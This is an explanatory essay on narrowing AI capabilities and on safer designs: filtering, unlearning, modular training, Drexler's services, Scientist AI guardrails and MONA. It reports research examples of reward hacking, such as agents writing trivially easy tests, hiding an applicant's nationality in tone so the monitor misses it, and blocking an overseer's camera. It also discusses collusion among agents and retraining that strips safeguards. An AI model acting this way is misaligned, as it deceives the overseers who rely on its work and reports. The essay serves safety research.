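Developers can cheaply keep a model from learning much about a chosen subject if they act during pretraining. Removing the knowledge afterwards works much less well, because a little retraining usually restores it. None of the methods tried so far removes general reasoning ability, and it's unclear whether any could without ruining the model.

The evidence comes from experiments that narrowed small models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the size of K2-Horizon's largest model.

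### Training on one task from the start

The simplest way to get a narrow model is to train it only on its intended task, as AlphaFold's developers did. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) looked for conditions under which this fails and constructed an example from parity problems.

The parity of a list of ones and zeros is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. In the task, the network receives a list of ones and zeros and several switches. Each switch stands for a fixed set of positions in the list, which the network must learn from examples. When one switch is on, the network must give the parity of the digits at that switch's positions, or at all the switches' positions combined if several are on.

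Suppose the list is 1 0 1 1 0 1. Switch A stands for the first and fourth positions, and switch B for the second and sixth. A's positions contain two ones, so its answer is "even". B's positions contain a single one, so its answer is "odd". With both switches on, there are three ones and the answer is "odd". A network that can already solve A and B doesn't need to learn the combined task from scratch, because even plus odd is always odd.

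Without that shortcut, the combined task is very hard, because partial progress on parity doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found all but one of the relevant positions still does no better than guessing, since the missing bit has an even chance of flipping the answer.

In the main experiment, the list had 64 bits and each of four switches stood for 4 of them, so the combined task depended on 16. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. When networks trained on the four simple tasks as well as the combined one, 27 of 40 learned the combined task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it.

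The simple tasks in this experiment were components of the hard one, so the result shows that a narrow model may need to learn the prerequisites of its task, much as an algebra student needs arithmetic. The result is sometimes taken as a reason why narrow training can't work, but it doesn't show that a model needs unrelated knowledge such as Roman history. A developer who knew the prerequisites could include them and leave out everything else, though nobody has a complete list for a skill like programming.

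When training included the simple tasks, 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the combined task, even though they had no later layer in which to combine the simple answers. This hints that training on the simple tasks has a wider benefit. Michaud and colleagues describe their task as "fairly contrived" and say it's unclear whether real tasks show equally strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a large body of text.

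### Cutting down a broad model

If a skill requires broad training, a developer could train a general model and then delete the parts that other skills depend on. Researchers call this pruning. Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own set of neurons.

Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network could be made narrow, using networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks. They deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving the network's skill at one family, then retrained it briefly. Often some of its skill at the other family came back too. The two skills shared neurons, to a degree that varied a lot between networks.

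Extra training before the pruning helped. The researchers trained the network only on the wanted task, and minimised

L + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²),

where L is the error on that task, each group g holds the parameters θᵢ belonging to one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron now has to earn its place by reducing L, so training pushes the unneeded ones toward zero. After this treatment, the researchers could prune more neurons, and the unwanted skill no longer came back.

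They then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, into a Python specialist. They estimated how much each component contributed to predicting Python code, deleted (or "pruned") the least useful ones, and trained the remaining model on more Python. For comparison, they trained small models from scratch and by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. For a given model size and amount of Python data, the pruned models predicted Python best.

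The pruned model had a large head start, however, because it began with everything Llama had learned, and the comparison doesn't count that earlier training. Pruning also requires somebody to build the general model first. That is fine for a company that wants a cheaper product, but it doesn't help if building the general model is itself dangerous.

A second, more discouraging result is that after a moderate amount of retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that their method could find. They didn't test what the pruned model could still do outside Python, so nobody knows whether pruning made it narrower as well as smaller.

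### Leaving documents out

Data filtering avoids the problem of tangled skills because the model never sees the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, aiming for them to know as little as possible about weapons-related biology. They used harmless related facts as a stand-in for the dangerous material.

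Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking and go straight into the training data.
2. A small language model reads the rest and discards the ones it rates as likely to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The second stage used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. For the main part of pretraining, the team skipped that stage and dropped every document the first stage had flagged, 8.42% of the total. This removed some harmless biology, but the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

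The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

The team then retrained the filtered models on the biology they had missed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted learning it far longer than models protected by other methods. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and some failed even without an attacker. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

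This protection is modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used roughly 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good training data to be the larger obstacle. They note that the harmless stand-in material and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, which might stop an amateur but which a government could easily afford.

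### Filtering single tokens

Dropping whole documents from training data discards useful text when only one sentence is unwanted. It also misses unwanted fragments in documents that look harmless. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training data.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens from the training data instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous skill, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to estimate whether it is medical, since a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. The training program then either hides the medical tokens from the model or lets the model read them without learning to predict them.

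Filtering tokens could do as much damage to medical knowledge as filtering documents, with less harm to biology knowledge. The researchers measured the damage by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the token-filtered model, and about one-thirtieth of that used to train the document-filtered model.

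The figure of 7,000 probably overstates the model's lack of medical knowledge. A model that was never trained to produce medical words will give them very low probabilities, even where it has partly learned the facts. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this measure favours their method, so they also tested the model with questions. It scored near chance on two medical exams. Its answers to common health questions were at least ten times less likely to be judged correct, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Its scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

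Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but then the model gets worse at everything.

After the same training to refuse health questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't start refusing other requests. One might expect the opposite from Anthropic's argument that limited knowledge can make a model unsafe, since an ignorant model can't recognise what it should refuse. Rathi and Radford think the filtered model only had to learn to decline whatever looked unfamiliar. That would also explain why the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer couldn't easily get such a model to discuss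 one and refuse the other.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

A model can also learn what it needs while someone is using it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the questions are hard for anyone but an expert. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right abstract.

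So filtering had removed the facts but not the model's ability to read about them and use them. Any filtered model with a search tool could look up the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the relevant paper could read it without the model's help, which limits the added danger. But that assumes the person can understand the paper, and language models are especially good at explaining difficult texts to beginners.

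Circuit breaking did better here. Models with this protection often failed to answer even when given the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave the best results against most attacks. But none of the tested defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

This weakness can be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers. The company could train one model without knowledge of virology for all its users, and connect it to a virology library only for vetted researchers. But the plan depends on controlling what goes into the prompt, and the company can't stop a user from pasting in a virology paper.

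### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help someone who already has a trained model. Unlearning alters the trained model itself. A leading method called RMU retrains the model so that its internal response to unwanted text moves toward a random pattern, while its response to other text stays the same.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared RMU with methods that act during pretraining. They trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. Then they retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it could predict biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

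| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 350 | 92 million |
| Confining biology to a removable part of the network | 350 | 92 million |

Unlearning seems to suppress knowledge without erasing it, so a little training restores access to it. Rathi and Radford found that as models grow, RMU, an unlearning method, loses robustness faster than data filtering does. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many training tokens to undo token removal, a form of filtering, as to undo RMU.

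One way to make unlearning last is to use the altered model as a teacher. In 2025, Lee and colleagues trained a new model from scratch to imitate one that had undergone unlearning, and according to Rathi and Radford the new model could match one trained only on harmless data. The new model copies the teacher's behaviour without access to the knowledge still hidden in it, so an attacker should have much less to recover. But the developer has to train a second model, and O'Brien and colleagues note that this work covered only models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps.

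### Confining a subject to a removable part

Filtering and unlearning both leave a model without knowledge of the subject, but some customers have good reasons to want that knowledge, such as a vaccine laboratory that needs virology. Training a separate model for every kind of customer would be extremely expensive.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes controlling where in the network each piece of knowledge ends up. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every parameter. With gradient routing, the adjustment to parameter θᵢ after example x is, in the simplest case,

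−η × mᵢ(x) × ∂L/∂θᵢ,

where L is the model's error on x, η sets the size of each step, and mᵢ(x) is usually 1 or 0. Setting mᵢ(x) to 0 stops the example from changing that parameter. A virology paper can then teach only the parameters set aside for virology, and the developer can delete those later.

Shilov and colleagues improved on this method, and their version is in the last row of the table above. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. This made training on everything else about 5 or 6% less efficient.

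Their method resisted retraining no better than strict filtering did, but it copes better with labelling mistakes. In another experiment, they trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, tried to confine the Spanish to one part of the network so they could remove it, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, which is less than 1% as many. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly adjusts that part too, whereas with filtering, every Spanish token that slips through trains the whole model. The proportion that leaked into the rest of the network fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

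Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. They added small modules to each layer of the network, so that a layer's main computation becomes

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h).

Here h is the input to the layer, E₁ is a large core that is always on, and each remaining E is a module for one subject, which the operator switches on (m = 1) or off (m = 0). The four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Four switches give 16 combinations, so one training run could supply 16 versions of the model.

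The modular model came close to separately filtered models at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, it did much better than filtering. On the subjects they had switched off, it predicted text about as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Even the 60% figure overstates how much the model knows about those subjects, because predicting a virology paper mostly takes general knowledge of English and of how scientists write. Roland and colleagues suggest this is why the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size, since larger models have already learned the general part and improve mainly by learning the subject.

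A simpler approach worked about as well when every document had a label. It was to train a core model on filtered data and then give it a small add-on, called an adapter, for each subject. Unlike the modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on.

Roland and colleagues attacked the modules with only about half a million tokens, hundreds of times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, so the modules have passed an easier test. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the later stages of training. That is a large gap, because RL, which now supplies much of what makes a model useful as an agent, could spread a subject back into the core. The complete model, with every module, also still exists on the developer's servers, where someone could steal it.

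### A model that knows only science

All of these methods take a broad model and leave something out. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes an approach that starts narrow, which he calls STEM AI. A developer would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't thinking about anything else.

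The main thing missing from such a model would be knowledge of people. Hubinger cites *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, on why this gap could be valuable. A system without a detailed model of human behavior would be much less able to deceive people. This applies directly to Cotra's story, in which Alex deceives its evaluators because it understands them. Hubinger also thinks that modelling an agent, such as a human, makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

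Hubinger raises several problems with limiting a model to one subject. Such a model might still design another system that thinks about other things. The most capable science models might also end up with aims that conflict with human interests, even if they know nothing about humans. And since the model couldn't reason about people, it couldn't help researchers align later systems with what people want. It might speed up the development of technology, including AI, without making any of it safer.

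He still thought the benefits could be enormous, because curing major diseases may not require a system that understands people. Six years later, the strongest systems in mathematics are general language models, so a developer who took this approach would probably have to accept a weaker model, at least at first.

Another difficulty is that information about people is much harder to filter out of training data than biology. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text that Shilov and colleagues used in their filtering experiments, and a classifier could pick out most of it. But almost everything humans write carries traces of people. Textbook writers anticipate their readers' confusion, and a programmer's comment may explain what a customer wanted. Formal proofs and the output of physics simulations contain fewer of these traces, but they cover much less of science.

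This kind of narrowing also would not prevent misuse, because a model trained on all of biology would contain the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues tried to leave out.

### Keeping an agent inside one job

Hubinger's other narrow proposal restricts what an agent does. In narrow reward modelling, people judge an agent's attempts at one kind of task. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains to earn the predicted reward. The agent also learns to halt when a situation differs too much from its training. Throughout, people use tools to inspect the inside of both networks for deception or other dangerous behaviour.

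The halting rule could guard against mistakes like the CoinRun agent's, but only if the agent can tell which changes matter. A level with the coin in a new place looks almost the same to a person, and an agent that stopped at every difference that small would stop too often to be useful.

The reward model also has to be right in every situation the agent treats as familiar. Hubinger worries that the agent could learn to fool the people who judge it. One safeguard would be to check that the agent is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only the reward for its next step, but that would rule out most jobs in which early decisions bring later benefits. An agent that optimized reward over a whole attempt at the task, and nothing after it, could do more of those jobs, but Hubinger expects that property to be harder to verify.

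If the agent started as a broadly pretrained model, as nearly all language agents now do, these restrictions would not reduce what it knows. They would apply only as long as the halting rule worked.

### Why facts are easier to remove than reasoning

Filtering training data is most likely to work on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why their filter worked when others' attempts to filter out toxic text had mixed results. Some models trained on cleaner data were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so there is no particular set of documents to remove.

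Reasoning is probably hard to filter out of training data because, like rudeness and unlike virology, it appears in many kinds of text. A model can learn to follow an argument step by step from mathematics, legal judgments, program code or detective stories. If a developer removed every document containing an inference, there would be very little left to train on.

Hacking falls somewhere in between. In the experiment by Roland and colleagues, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from ordinary program code. Switching the module off made the model worse at predicting security papers, but the researchers didn't test whether it also made the model worse at finding flaws in software. There is reason to doubt it, since finding the OpenBSD flaw took the same skills that programmers use for debugging. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible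 to separate a dangerous skill from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

Rathi and Radford similarly note that their own classifier looks for tokens that contain medical knowledge. The tokens that most improve a capability may be different ones, and the classifier could miss some of them.

How far a model can be narrowed may depend on what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A general model might be a large collection of separate mechanisms, each suited to certain tasks, in which case developers should eventually be able to extract the ones they need and build a specialist as good as the original. Or it might apply a single method to everything, in which case a narrow model of equal strength could be very hard to build.

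The results on transfer don't settle the question. Cheng and colleagues found that gains transferred between some subjects but not others, which suggests that ability is partly general and partly specific to a subject. But the gains that transferred may have come from knowledge the models already had.

If the reasoning can't be removed, a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still work on it when given the right documents. Filtering therefore protects best where the operator also controls what the model can read. The operator loses that control once people can download the model and run it themselves.

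## Can other designs give general ability without a general agent?

Three proposals accept broad ability and limit something other than the subjects a model is trained on. Eric Drexler would divide work among many limited services. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would build a system that makes predictions but doesn't act. Researchers at Google DeepMind would train agents so that they gain nothing from setting up future rewards.

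Each design could plausibly make advanced AI safer, but nobody has shown that any of them works at the scale of today's leading models. The people running any of these systems can also put back the property that its design removed, sometimes without meaning to.

### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services. A service does a job, such as translating a document, and then stops. According to the summary in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, each service has a bounded task and bounded resources, and it aims to do the current job well without trying to shape the whole future.

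No fixed list of services could cover every task, so Drexler includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its operating theatres and nobody sells one. One service could turn the request into a specification, another could train a candidate program, and a third could test it. The hospital would then have a new bounded service, which other hospitals could use too.

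Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition, a collection of AI services that could develop new capabilities would be generally intelligent, even if no single service were a general agent. He also expects AI to speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself, because AI research consists of tasks that services could automate.

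Drexler argues that a service can have broad knowledge and still be limited to a narrow task. A translator, for example, works better if it knows a lot about the world. This makes his services quite different from models trained on filtered data. He also argues that a group of agents need not behave like a single agent with one goal, because its members can compete with and criticise one another. For example, a developer could reward one service for designing a bridge and another for finding faults in the design.

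### A drug project split among services

Imagine that a company wants to develop a new drug and divides the work like this:

| Job | What it produces | When people can judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | The shape of a protein involved in the disease | Within weeks, by measuring the protein |
| Molecule design | A list of molecules that might bind to it | Within months, in the laboratory |
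| Toxicity prediction | Warnings about dangerous candidates | Over months or years, in animals and then people |
| Trial design | A plan for testing the drug on patients | Partly in advance, through expert review |
| Project direction | Decisions about which disease to pursue, what to fund and when to stop | Perhaps ten years later |

The first four jobs suit bounded services fairly well, and AlphaFold already does the first. The fifth requires long-range planning. Somebody has to decide whether to spend another two years on a weak candidate or start again, and the right choice depends on everything that happens afterwards.

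The company could leave this job to a human director, and the services would still save a huge amount of work without any AI system pursuing a ten-year goal. Alternatively, the company could train an overseer service to direct the others and reward it for profitable drugs, probably in simulated projects, since real ones take too long. That overseer would be an agent pursuing a long-term goal with the help of expert services. If it learned that a badly designed trial can hide side effects, it could order one without explaining why to the services that wrote the protocol and analysed the data.

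A third possibility is to split the director's job as well. One service could forecast each candidate's chance of success, another could estimate costs and a third could list options, with a person choosing among them. Drexler argues that high-level design work breaks down into distinct subtasks that are not agent-like. Ngo guessed that Drexler would say the same about the overseer, and thought their real disagreement was over how well a divided overseer would compete with a unified one.

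### Would the services grow back together?

Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that many complex tasks can be split up. To write his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, essays and background knowledge, and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that did the writing. An AI system could have separate parts, but Ngo expected it to work much better if training shaped the parts and the connections between them. People would then no longer know what each part did, and Drexler's proposal depends on each service having a known task.

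Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, combining the services in one system is more efficient. Current practice supports this objection, since developers sell the same general model to customers in unrelated trades. Drexler's argument about broad knowledge is compatible with this, but services built on the same model also have its faults.

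Companies might also remove the human director. Ngo argued that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive, and it may well give the combined system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous. But Drexler argues in his report that competition gives companies little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that human oversight adds value.

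Drexler's point is stronger for slow decisions than for fast ones. If AI does nearly all the analysis, a director can spend a day checking a ten-year plan, and the delay will do the company almost no harm. If someone has to approve every move of an agent fighting off a cyberattack, the delay could mean the company loses its network. Even for slow decisions, the director may end up approving whatever the system recommends, much as drivers follow a navigation app unless it sends them down a closed road.

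Tools may tend to become agents because buyers have reason to prefer agents, even when a tool would give equally good advice. An agent can notice that it lacks data, get it, and try again after a failure, whereas a tool has to wait for a person at each step. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". Developers' behavior largely fits this view, since they now train their leading models to carry out long tasks.

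Ngo still thought services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system surpassed humans at nearly everything. He also considered a superintelligent collection of services much less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. But he expected somebody to build unified agents eventually, and thought researchers should concentrate on those because they pose the larger risk. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points of risk, slightly more than the 4.5 removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths.

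### General ability from combined systems

If Drexler is right that a collection can be general when its parts are not, then testing each part separately isn't enough, because the parts may have abilities together that none has alone. Every service in the drug project could pass its own safety test even though together they could design a poison, order the ingredients and write a convincing cover story. Combining systems has improved performance in mathematics, where Google DeepMind's team of agents outperformed the single model it was built from, though partly by using more computation.

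Drexler acknowledges that his model brings "ample risks". Services could help people build dangerous agents, and he calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services. The order in which services arrive may also matter, because a harmful one might easily come first. A tool for designing toxic molecules can be quite narrow, while a service that judges whether a research programme is wise needs broad understanding.

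Collusion is another danger. Drexler argues that collusion among question-answering systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, although some conditions make it easier. Conditions were favourable in the attack on Hugging Face because the agents came from one developer that had trained its models to work together. Collusion could be harder among Drexler's services if different companies trained them on different data and rewarded some for exposing the mistakes of others. This is a reason to use systems that differ in these ways rather than many copies of one model.

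### A predictor that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system with very broad knowledge. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Scientist AI has intelligence, but by design it has no goals, and it can only output probabilities.

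A pure text predictor doesn't meet this description, because it learns to continue text as people would, and people have goals, tell lies and want to survive. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a system that treats a sentence in its data as something a person wrote, and estimates separately whether it is true. If a company's brochure describes a drug as harmless, the system should consider that the drug may be harmless, but also that the company wants to sell it.

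Scientist AI has two parts. The first generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight proportional to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

Short theories that fit the data well get the most weight. The second part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = Σ (weight of theory × P(answer if that theory is true)),

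where the weights add up to 1. Suppose two theories explain a drug's test results equally well. One gives a 1% chance of liver damage in patients, and the other, which is two bits longer, gives 60%. The shorter theory gets four times the weight, so the average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60%, or 12.8%. A system that settled on the shorter theory would report 1%, and the company might go ahead with a dangerous trial.

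Nobody can list every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both parts. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the question-answering network largely on synthetic examples generated from the theories. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing well takes a large network. A program given the rules can generate as many practice games as it needs. But people supply the rules of Go, whereas Scientist AI has to discover the rules it works from. Bengio and colleagues concede that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn its model of the world.

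In the drug project, Scientist AI could answer questions and suggest the experiment that would most reduce the uncertainty between competing theories. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data. Bengio and colleagues conclude that much of science doesn't need an AI agent. But they recognise that a system that chooses experiments for the information they provide might propose tampering with the source of that information, so they would explicitly exclude such plans.

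### A guardrail for agents

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance that the action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that proposes a software patch, and recommends combining the guardrail's prediction with independent verification and operational controls.

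The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might find an action whose harm the guardrail can't foresee. So this plan requires a second very powerful AI system, trained differently from the agent.

Narrow agents are easier to guard. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general predictor to write training data for an agent in one field, leaving subjects such as persuasion and hacking out of the data. They think such an agent could be superhuman in its field yet unable to escape human control by itself. A drug-design agent might then be fairly safe, because its knowledge and available actions would be limited to laboratory work.

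But Bengio and colleagues take collusion more seriously than Drexler does. If narrow agents try to preserve themselves and have complementary skills, they may do together what none could do alone. Two agents could cooperate without being trained to, because cooperating helps each achieve its goals. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider a system with no agency the safest kind of AI, safer even than a narrow agent.

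### Can people turn the predictor into an agent?

They can, and the method is simple. Suppose an operator of Scientist AI wants a drug approved as fast as possible:

1. The operator asks what a skilled director with that goal would do next.
2. A program carries out the most probable answer, for instance by sending an email or ordering a test.
3. The program adds the result to the next question and asks again.

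Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, but here the growing question serves as its memory. The operator supplies the goal, and the program supplies the ability to act. This setup restores everything that Bengio and colleagues removed, without changing the predictor. They describe this kind of misuse and warn that it could happen inadvertently.

An agent built this way would still have some advantages over one trained with RL. People could read its goal, and the predictor would have no reason to hide a flaw in the plan. But an honest predictor might correctly predict that a ruthless director would conceal the side effects, and the program would then conceal them. Bengio and colleagues admit that asking for plans can bring back the dangers of maximising reward, because the plans most likely to succeed may include grabbing power or exploiting loopholes.

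Bengio and colleagues' main technical answer to misuse is to use another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail on both questions and answers. This could work while the operator keeps the guardrail on, but someone who stole the system, or a government that wanted a weapon, could run it without one. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone can't solve this, and they also call for laws and treaties. Bengio made a similar point about misuse "in the wrong hands" in his interview with Fortune.

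A prediction can also affect the world without anyone building such a loop. If the system predicts that investors will abandon the drug company, the prediction may scare them off and come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That removes the feedback, but makes the answer less useful to an operator who needs to know what will happen once investors have seen it.

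### Progress at LawZero

Bengio now leads LawZero, a Montreal non-profit developing Scientist AI. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe its aim as pursuing intelligence while limiting goals and affordances.

LawZero's biggest published advance is a mathematical safety argument from July, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The argument requires that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The predictor learns only from a fixed dataset, so it has no direct incentive to steer events. LawZero also plans for the loop described above. Any agency a system needs would come from ordinary code that people can inspect, and the predictor would check each output.

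The check compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. It blocks the answer when

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α,

where p₁ is the predicted chance of harm with the answer, p₀ is the chance without it, and α is a limit that people choose. If an answer raises the chance of harm from 1% to 5%, the difference is about 1.65, so a limit of 1 would block it.

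The paper then addresses how likely training is to produce a predictor that remains dangerous despite this check. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. As a rough illustration, suppose a disaster required 30 particular mistakes, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring. The chance of all 30 occurring would be 10⁻³⁰. The paper's theorem is more complicated, but it also relies on dangerous combinations being rare and on training not favouring them.

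The main worry is the assumption that mistakes are independent, because real mistakes often share a cause. For example, a predictor that underrates any harm that takes years to appear could make all 30 mistakes for that one reason. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors should be rare, but the theorem assumes this and doesn't prove it for a real neural network.

The guarantee also excludes misuse and harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper specifies what the program that separates claims from facts must do, without providing a finished algorithm. LawZero has a detailed argument for how a safe predictor could work, but its July paper doesn't demonstrate one at the scale of current leading models.

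In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a more modest short-term version, which would fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. It could be ready much sooner, but it would start from a model trained to imitate people, which the long-term plan is meant to avoid.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the agent and limit how far ahead its training rewards it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary RL, an agent learns to choose the action that maximises

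reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An early action can therefore earn credit for making later cheating possible. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

reward now + approval now.

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another AI system, but it must judge the action without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer recognises each step as sensible. It has no incentive to learn a plan whose early steps look pointless and are useful only because of a later trick.

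Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings and gave both kinds of agent the same reward signals in the two that used language models:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then earned reward for code that passed them. Ordinary RL taught it to write tests that were correct but far too easy, for example with the same answer to all of them. It scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones.
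- **Loan decisions.** A model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary RL taught the model to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never noticed. With MONA, nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as possible without it.
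- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent in a small grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. Agents trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. Agents trained with MONA pushed in one.

The box game shows why the horizon matters. The agent lost 0.01 points per move. If the honest route took 5 moves and the cheat took 20, the honest agent would score 0.95 and the cheating agent 1.80, so ordinary RL would favour cheating. With MONA, pushing a box in front of the camera earns no points by itself, and the overseer has no reason to approve of it.

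In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on results. They let a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and rewarded summaries that led to good decisions. The agent soon learned to hide nationality again. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible in advance, so a developer who tries to improve the approval by checking outcomes can undo the protection.

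### What MONA costs and leaves unsolved

MONA can't reward a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have had difficulty producing that move, if it could have produced it at all. In the drug project, an agent trained with MONA might never learn to run a strange early experiment that would have led to a cure.

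MONA also takes a lot of work to oversee because it needs a judgement at each step, whereas ordinary RL can work with one score at the end of a task. An AI overseer would reduce the human work, but the agent would be trained on the overseer's mistakes.

MONA doesn't stop cheating that takes a single step. In the programming test, a model could still write code that recognises the expected questions and prints the stored answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough that it can be judged and can't do serious damage. The agent also still benefits from persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

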